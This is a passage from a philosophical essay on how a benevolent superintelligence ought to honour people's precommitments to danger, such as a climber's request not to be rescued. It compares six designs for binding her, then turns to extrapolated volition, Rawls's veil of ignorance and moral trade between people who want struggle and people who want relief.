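Hobbes's argument assumes that the Ana in the crevasse is entitled to cancel what the Ana at base camp arranged. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) casts doubt on this. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her that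 if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man she married as gone. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may feel that this older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

By the same reasoning, Ana can't cancel the instructions she gave when she was calm, even if she is now terrified in a crevasse. But the nobleman's wife has the peasants to think of, and her husband loses only land, whereas Ana would lose her life and her death would help no one. The nobleman also changed over decades, while Ana changed in a minute and would probably want to climb again once she was warm.

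That last difference could count in favor of the calm Ana. In 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported asking a small group of women about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. Most preferred to avoid anesthesia before labor, but they tended to want it in the middle of labor and preferred to avoid it again a month later. The view people hold before and after an ordeal may be more truly their own than the one they hold during it.

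If the superintelligence ignores Ana's pleas, however, she will have no afterwards in which to say whether it was right. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, recalls a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them not to. Most viewers will side with the sailors, because the burning saves his life and, unlike Ana, he may later thank them for it.

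Some people with bipolar disorder bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did. While they are well, they write instructions asking doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law provides for such instructions. When Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with the disorder in Britain, about four in five of those who answered supported the idea. The instructions take effect when illness has impaired the person's judgment. Fear of dying is not an illness, although lack of oxygen might impair Ana's judgment.

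The directives also ask for help, while Ana would be asking the superintelligence to withhold it. A closer parallel is a patient who refuses life-saving treatment in advance. In England and Wales, such a refusal applies only once the patient can no longer decide, and until then the patient may withdraw it at any time. By that rule, if Ana is awake and lucid, her shout would be enough to withdraw her earlier request.

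Mill, who generally let people run their own risks, also objected to giving up the power to change one's mind. In *On Liberty*, he argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and this choice would end it, so the principle can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Nozick would allow even this contract. Mill also doubted that any agreement should be completely irrevocable unless it concerned money or something worth money. On his view, Ana may climb as dangerously as she likes and stake her savings on staying, but she may not oblige anyone to ignore her.

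Existing practice is mostly consistent with Mill's view. People can bind their later selves when the binding costs them money or is likely to leave them healthier. They can rarely do so when it would lead to their death, and none of these cases is a good reason to change that for Ana.

### Signing without knowing

Even if the calm Ana has authority, she may not have known what she was agreeing to. The gym members in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues misjudged how they would feel about exercise, even though they had done it many times. Ana has never lain in a crevasse with a broken leg, so she may be even more likely to misjudge how she would feel there.

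A superintelligence could tell her the exact odds, show her how other climbers had behaved in their last hours, and lower her into a crevasse on a rope for a night. Some climbers would change their minds after one night. If she still wanted a zone without rescue after ten, her choice would hardly be naive. But the rehearsal leaves out the knowledge that nobody is coming, which is probably the worst part.

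Her circumstances can change too. On the first of June, Ana agrees to a month without rescue, and on the twelfth her sister has a baby three months early. Rehearsal could not have prepared her for how she would feel about dying on the thirteenth. The superintelligence could pass on the news and ask her again, but if she gets a new chance to leave whenever something important happens, her agreement doesn't bind her very tightly.

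### Six ways to bind Ana

Different designs answer these difficulties differently. The table assumes that Ana has fallen, that she is conscious, and that she wants to live.

| Design | What she still had at stake | What happens in the crevasse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help comes a day after she asks | The climb, some comfort, and her life in an emergency | She lives only if she can last a day | Treats a fatal fall like a bad mood |
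| She pays a penalty for leaving | The climb and whatever she pledged | She pays and lives | Can't outweigh fear of death |
| A safe word ends the climb | The climb | She says it and lives | Removes mortal danger |
| A trustee decides | The climb, and perhaps her life | The trustee has to choose | A kind trustee will give in |
| No rescuer is within reach | The climb and her life | She climbs out or dies | Somebody has to arrange the absence |
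| A simulation, with her memory of real life removed | Her time, though she believes it is her life | She dies there and wakes up | She can't withdraw a consent she has forgotten |

A delay works for long, dull hardship, such as a winter on a farm, where a request made in a bad hour can wait until morning. The superintelligence could answer at once when someone is in mortal danger. That would protect Ana, but it would also reward recklessness, because a climber tired of waiting for her lift home could get one immediately by walking towards a cliff.

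A penalty only works if it takes away something the person values. Money would be useless in a world as rich as the one in Wales's novel, and a donation to charity means little if nobody is poor. A kind superintelligence would also be tempted to refund the penalty afterwards. Exclusion might work better, because the superintelligence can't easily make up for it. For example, a climbing club could impose a ten-year ban from its mountain on anyone who calls for rescue.

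*What Happens When Your Character Dies in World of Warcraft* (Connolly, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the Hardcore mode Blizzard plans for a new version of the game, *World of Warcraft: Forever*. A character who dies there can come back to life by moving to the ordinary game. Players can take their Hardcore rewards with them, but can't bring progress from the ordinary game into Hardcore. The player keeps the character, but it loses its place among those who have never died. This protects the stakes inside the activity, much as the Navy's brass bell does, but gives up those outside it. It would probably satisfy a climber who mainly wants to know if she can do it.

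A safe word is useful even when Ana is in no danger, because the superintelligence no longer has to guess whether she means it when she curses the mountain and begs to go home. She can complain as much as she likes, and it won't intervene until she says the word. Making the word long and awkward would keep her from saying it on impulse, but she might then be too cold or concussed to remember it. If she were dying and got one syllable wrong, the superintelligence would have to decide whether to treat that as a request to stop.

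A trustee would make the decision instead of the superintelligence. Suppose Ana chooses Clara, who knows her well and can tell despair from a bad temper. Clara might reasonably refuse to send help on a cold night but agree to after a fall. If Ana wants a trustee who would refuse even then, she has to find someone willing to listen to her die, and it isn't obvious that anyone should accept the job. The superintelligence would also be listening, and would have the same reasons to overrule Clara as it had to break its own promise.

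Ulysses avoided this problem by plugging his crew's ears with wax. They didn't have to harden their hearts, because they couldn't hear him or the song. The superintelligence could likewise remove every sensor and machine from a mountain range, so that the nearest help was three days away and no plea could reach it. It would decide to do this while Ana was still calm and on level ground, when her wishes were clear and she could still turn back. Of the six designs, only this one gives her the real danger she asked for with any reliability.

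It also has a drawback that the wax did not. Ulysses's crew kept him alive, whereas the superintelligence would withdraw knowing that people would die. If 10,000 people climb there and one in 5,000 dies calling for help, it can expect two such deaths, though it may not know whose. Schelling pointed out in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives that people tend to accept deaths like these more easily than the death of someone they can name. But a superintelligence might be able to predict from the weather and Ana's habits that she is one of the two. If it lets her go anyway, it has refused in advance to rescue her. If it stops her, everyone it allows through will know that they are probably safe.

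Climbers could also never be sure that all the machines were gone, because a superintelligence that cared about the climbers might leave a small one behind.

A simulation avoids the deaths. Like Alexander's would-be Napoleons, Ana could forget her real life and climb believing that a fall would kill her. Her fear and her decisions about when to turn back would be real. If she died in the simulation, she would wake at home and learn that she had never been in danger. That might disappoint her, but she could try again.

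The pain would be real too, and so might the harm she did to the simulated people, if they could feel. Alexander wonders what it would be like to enter a simulation of nineteenth-century America, forget everything one had learned since, and wake to find that one had owned slaves and never questioned it. A person can agree to risk her own comfort, but she can hardly agree in advance to whatever she may do once she has forgotten what she believes.

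The superintelligence may still hear Ana plead for help even if she has forgotten that she is in a simulation. In the simulated crevasse, she doesn't know that there is anyone to ask, but she may well pray. This prayer would be easier to leave unanswered because she will be home and unhurt within hours. It would be much harder if she were living a whole life there, with forty years of misery ahead of her. And if the superintelligence wakes anyone who prays in earnest, prayer works as a safe word, even though she doesn't know it.

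## What people would agree to on full reflection

Before Ana climbs, people have to choose a rule for whether the superintelligence wakes her when she prays in the simulated crevasse. Ana and Ben may never agree on how to live, however long they think, but they could still accept the same rule. Extrapolated volition, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, applies to rules as well as to lives. Would strivers and those wanting relief both choose the opt-in arrangement on full reflection?

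### Agreeing on a rule

Free choice requires people to give up less than any single way of life would. If everyone had to live the same way, either Ana would have to give up her mountain or Ben would have to give up his cure. Under the opt-in arrangement, each only has to tolerate how the other lives.

Arbital illustrates this kind of agreement with two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and a compromise figure would satisfy neither of them. They could still agree to let the AI weigh the evidence by rules they both accept, and would find this easiest before it had announced a result. But at least one of the scientists must be wrong about the electron's mass, while Ana and Ben need a rule that works even if neither of them is wrong.

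The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to look for such rules in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People design a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it, so they can't favor themselves. Yudkowsky uses a similar device. If someone advised him to build a superintelligence that gave the adviser the world, he would delete the adviser's name and ask what general policy was left. He also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who want to avoid ruining the future and ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that he could accept and that would rescue him from his deepest errors, and they should follow it themselves in case they have made errors too.

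Strivers can try the same exercise by imagining that everyone building the superintelligence wants relief. The builders would ignore a request to keep humanity struggling, but they might well agree to let each person decide.

Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether they will wake up as a person like Ana or a person like Ben. The invented numbers from earlier, in which hardship gave Ana 10 and Ben 2 and relief gave Ana 4 and Ben 9, show why someone in that position would favor free choice. The last row assumes that resisting the easy option lowers each striver's score by 4 points, as in the example of the tempting hot bath.

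| Rule | Average if half are strivers | Average if three quarters are strivers | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship for all | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Relief for all | 6.5 | 5.25 | 4 |
| Free choice | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9 |
| Free choice with temptation | 7.5 | 6.75 | 6 |

Free choice has the higher average whatever the share of strivers, unless the option of relief tempts people. In that case, hardship for all has the higher average once strivers make up more than about 64% of the population. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil of ignorance should go by the average, so in a population made up mostly of strivers he might have to take away the option of relief. Rawls thought they should protect whoever ends up worst off, which still favors free choice, because the worst-off person scores 6 under it and 2 under hardship for all.

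Either way, a person who might wake up as Ben has a strong reason to want a way out of hardship, and one who might wake up as Ana wants a way out of comfort. Neither needs to be able to leave just by saying a word. A village that bans help inside its borders, or a rule requiring a day's notice, could spare Ana some of the 4 points and still let Ben leave.

The veil works less well for people with convictions about how others should live, because Rawls's version hides those convictions too. Someone who believes that humanity should earn its future may object that the veil settles the matter by making them forget the very belief they wanted to contribute. Someone who thinks nobody should ever be in agony could say the same. The argument for convergence is therefore strong for people who mainly care about their own difficulty, but much weaker for people with such convictions.

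### Who should choose the rule

A superintelligence shouldn't necessarily start with the opt-in arrangement, even if everyone would end up choosing it. Yudkowsky considered a design that gives each individual their own wish and rejected it as a starting point, though he thought it could make sense as the final result. He calls the move from collective to individual choice a "one-way hatch". If a superintelligence starts from what humanity as a whole would want, humanity can decide to let everyone choose separately, but if it starts from separate wishes, nobody has the authority to change the rules that govern how those wishes interact.

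The programmers would therefore have to get those permanent rules right on the first try. They would have to decide who counts as an individual, including whether chimpanzees do, and how people may affect one another. For example, a strict individual rule might stop a friend from turning up uninvited at Ana's base camp and talking her out of the climb, because Ana never agreed to the visit. Yudkowsky suspects that most people would want to keep some effects of this kind, and calls their possibility "a deep fundamental of human existence".

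Yudkowsky printed an exchange with a reader named Christian Rovner, who made the libertarian case and was troubled that a majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky admits in his essay that this could happen, and that 80% of humanity might even vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He asked whether Rovner would want an inalienable right that only a small minority believed in to have power over people who didn't. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was already an individual system. Rovner protested that libertarians don't impose their will on others, and Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner thought he understood but said it still felt uncomfortable.

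Rovner had reason to be uncomfortable, because people get individual choice only if the majority allows it. If most people's extrapolated wishes favored compulsory struggle, Ben could be stuck with his disease as permanently as with a programmer's mistake. Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong. He defends it as the more cautious bet, and says he would start from individuals if that were the choice people could later reverse. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who may look at the outcome and stop everything but may not change any details. He guesses that humanity would soon adopt a bill of rights, but he won't write one himself because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong.

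A collective starting point has a practical advantage for strivers. If people drifted away from the hard islands, humanity could agree to slow the departures or help people return. Under a fixed individual rule, each person could only choose their own island, even as others left.

### Easier to veto than to steer

A collective also has to decide how much agreement it needs before it acts. Yudkowsky first proposed that a superintelligence should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Preventing one narrow outcome leaves the rest of the future open, while steering humanity into one closes off everything else. In his example, our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes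 we have.

The proposal also takes account of how strongly people feel. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%.

The rule gives different answers about difficulty depending on how people describe the choice. A few strivers could block Ben's cure if curing him counts as steering the future, but a few people who want relief could block leaving him ill if that counts as an outcome to prevent. Both descriptions are accurate, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

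Considering what people would agree to on full reflection is more helpful when we ask which mistakes they could correct. A superintelligence can publish Ana's proof later but can't make it secret again, so a cautious rule would give weight to people who want to wait. When a patient is dying, waiting is the mistake that can't be corrected, so the same caution favors treatment. Caution also counts against forcing either way of life on everyone. Compulsory hardship and compulsory relief would both confine all of humanity to a narrow way of living, and a determined minority could veto either. Optional help is harder to veto, although someone who feels harmed by the mere offer could still try.

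Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says he removed the rule from his starting design within two days. He had realized that if a superintelligence started by requiring broad agreement for every change, changing that requirement would also take broad agreement. He kept the rule as a feature of a world that people might choose to live in, and would allow it at the start only if it didn't get in the way of finding better rules. A veto for strivers would have the same defect, because they could use it to block any proposal to take it away.

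### People who cannot choose

A rule that lets people choose doesn't settle what a superintelligence should do for someone who can't choose. Yudkowsky uses infants to argue against starting from individual wishes. A six-month-old has no plan to grow up; growing up is only in its genes and its parents' plans. If a superintelligence considered only the infant's mind, it might give the infant more and more of what six-month-olds want, and produce a sort of super-infant that never became an adult. Similarly, people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might no longer have wishes that would lead them to want a rescue.

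Yudkowsky compares leaving them that way to following philosophy off a cliff, though he allows that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with it. He suggests humanity might require a young mind to grow to a certain point, so a 6-year-old would have to become an 18-year-old before deciding what to do next.

A default like this would leave some difficulty in place. A baby who got everything by crying would have little reason to learn to talk, and a toddler who never fell would probably walk badly, but children don't need meningitis to develop. A reasonable default would be to cure the meningitis, allow the falls, and give the child a real choice later. A woman with dementia would get her mind back first and then choose what other help she wanted. Strivers and those wanting relief could both accept this because it gives people the ability to choose, which both sides already value.

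Animals are a harder case because most will never be able to choose. Arbital would count the extrapolated wishes of young children and of tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future that everyone else is shaping and partly because ignoring them would be unfair. It would not count animals' wishes, because these might turn out to be horrible and because people could still include them if they decided to on reflection. Animals wouldn't necessarily suffer from having no vote, since a few people who care strongly about them could outweigh a majority who would gain little from hurting them.

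Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is less reassuring. Many groups that suffered discrimination won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People might also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude, or even enjoy it. An arrangement that helps whoever asks does least for beings that can't or won't ask.

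Asking what an animal would want if it knew more may not help. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines deciding whether to put down a dog named Fido. We could enhance Fido until he understood the question, but he would then be more like a god than a dog, and it isn't clear why the god's opinion should decide what happens to the dog. Fido's pain is a better guide. A superintelligence can see that he is suffering and stop it without working out his philosophy of life. A healthy lion is a harder case, because a superintelligence could feed it without letting it kill anything, but somebody would have to decide whether a lion that never hunts has lost something.

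### Whether reflection has one answer

The argument for convergence assumes that people who can reflect would reach a definite answer by doing so. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that if nearly everyone who knows two pleasures clearly prefers one, it is the better pleasure. A superintelligence could check the assumption by applying Mill's test to whole ways of life, giving a hundred volunteers ten years of hard farming and ten years of ease and asking which they prefer.

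Mill says that if the judges disagree, the majority's verdict is final. But if 70 of the hundred preferred ease, Ana still wouldn't know whether she is more like the 70 or the 30, and Mill himself argued in *On Liberty* that people need different conditions to thrive. The judges' preferences would be useful evidence, but she would still have to choose for herself.

The life the judges have led may also have shaped their verdict. Mill, who noticed part of this problem, thought that people who turn from higher pleasures to lower ones have often lost the capacity to enjoy the higher ones, so their preference shouldn't count. Either side can use this argument. Strivers can say that ten years of ease made the volunteers soft, and those wanting relief can say that the farmers learned to love farm work because they had no alternative.

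Carlsmith describes two cases in which it is hard to tell whether an experience has taught people something or damaged their judgment. In one, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come out believing that bliss is the highest good. In the other, a novel that contains no falsehoods reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her the truth. To say what she would want on full reflection, we first have to decide whether that reflection includes reading the novel.

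We could at least check whether the order of experiences matters by having half the volunteers farm first and the other half rest first. The verdict would be more convincing if both groups agreed on it. If each group preferred whichever life it had lived most recently, the test would mostly have measured habit.

People may also be attached to their present amount of difficulty simply because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest a way to check for this kind of bias, using the example of a safe way to make people more intelligent. Anyone who thinks that both more and less intelligence would be bad owes us a reason for thinking the present level happens to be best, since only a few of the possible levels could be. LessWrong's *Reversal test* gives lifespan as another example. People who oppose longer lives should either favor shorter ones or have very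 strong reasons for thinking the present length is about right.

Hardly anyone who defends illness as good for humanity would release a new disease to improve people's characters, so under this test they need to explain why the existing number of diseases is the right one.

Ana can pass the test more easily than Ben, because she chose her mountain to suit her ability, while nobody chose the difficulty of his disease. She would dislike a much easier or much harder mountain, but her choice explains why this one is about right. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify the status quo. Clarke (2016) argues that their test is useful in fewer situations than they thought and that they missed one way of passing it.

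These checks can remove some bad reasons for disagreement. Yudkowsky hopes this will resolve much of it, because he thinks many disagreements come from factual mistakes, hasty thinking and impulses that people would rather not have. He also points out that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while kind wishes add up, as Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's wishes for everyone's good do. If Ana wants Ben to be well and Ben wants Ana to have a good climb, they are already close to an agreement.

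Forethought expects people's views to drift apart over time. Two people who start at the same place will still be close together after each walks ten meters, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. This suggests that agreement about curing Ben may be weak evidence of what he and Ana will want a thousand years later.

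Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to reflect. Ana could reflect in whatever way she now prefers, but she may be torn between several ways, or prefer a bad one. She could reflect in the way her ideal self would choose, but then we need to know which ideal self. He compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to choose one by voting with the best method. Ana's conclusions may also depend on which books she reads first and whom she meets.

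Reflection could also take Ana too far. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around. This "galaxy Joe" can't explain why, except by a vague comparison with happiness and abstract jazz. If an Ana with a brain that size said mountains were pointless, the Ana at base camp couldn't tell whether this was wisdom or a change of taste. Carlsmith thinks she may treat such a self as an adviser whose advice she is free to ignore. He thinks people can't just discover who they would become under ideal conditions, because they partly create themselves by choosing.

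This weakens any claim that everyone would agree on full reflection, but leaves room for partial agreement. Carlsmith expects that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they could. Likewise, hardly any of Ben's possible ideal selves would want to keep his disease. It is much less certain whether Ana's ideal self would still climb, and if Carlsmith is right, there may be no settled answer until she decides. That is a reason to let her decide, because a superintelligence that worked out her answer and acted on it would be making part of the decision for her.

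### Bargaining over what is left

People who still disagree after all this can make a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

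Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to give the money to Oxfam instead.

Strivers and those wanting relief could make similar deals. Suppose strivers lose 2 points if the superintelligence cures everyone without waiting for requests, and gain 5 if it leaves a reserve of unsolved problems. Those wanting relief gain 6 from the cures and lose 1 from the reserve. Each side would reject one of these policies on its own, but adopting both leaves strivers 3 points better off and those wanting relief 5 points better off.

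Some disputes are harder to divide, such as whether to publish one famous proof. When each side would rather have no deal than give in, Ord suggests a coin toss or a side payment, such as a donation to the other side's favorite charity. If the same kind of dispute recurs, the sides can take turns.

Moral trades are rare today partly because they require a lot of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal, which even Paul may not know. A superintelligence could check that people keep their promises and predict what they would otherwise have done. Those predictions would also help identify anyone who took up meat just to be rewarded for giving it up. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts nearly unbreakable and bargaining very easy.

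The result of a bargain depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't agree. If the superintelligence does nothing until everyone agrees, strivers can hold out while Ben gets sicker, and he will accept almost any terms. If it relieves everyone by default, he can hold out instead. Forethought also warns about threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover paid, and the animal lover would be worse off than if the two had never met.

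A 2023 note on Arbital shows how badly a poor starting point for negotiation could turn out. Suppose that if talks fail, the superintelligence picks one person at random to rule the world. Suppose also that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out the value of heaven, so that small group could demand nearly everything in return for doing no harm.

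The opt-in arrangement would be a much safer starting point. Ben would get his cure and Ana her mountain whether or not the talks succeeded, so neither could win concessions by threatening the other's way of life. They would bargain only over shared matters such as the reserve of problems. Someone who wants Ben to struggle might object that this starting point favors him, but behind the veil that person wouldn't know whether they were Ben.

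The best bargains give both sides what they want. Forethought calls the results "hybrid goods". One example is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would please people who value only pleasure as well as people who value wisdom. A mountain where climbers can fail but can't die might be a hybrid good for strivers and those wanting relief.

People who want nearly the same thing may find it harder to bargain. Forethought's example is two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Each has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer. Similarly, Ana could settle with Ben fairly quickly because he doesn't care who proves her theorem, but she would have more trouble with another mathematician who also wanted to prove it first.

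Bargains can also harm those who take no part in them. Ord notes that a moral trade is sure to improve the world only in the view of the people who make it, although he expects most trades to please outsiders too. Suppose strivers stop objecting to curing every human disease, and in return the other side agrees to leave wild animals as they are. Both sides might be satisfied, even though nobody had represented the animals' interests.
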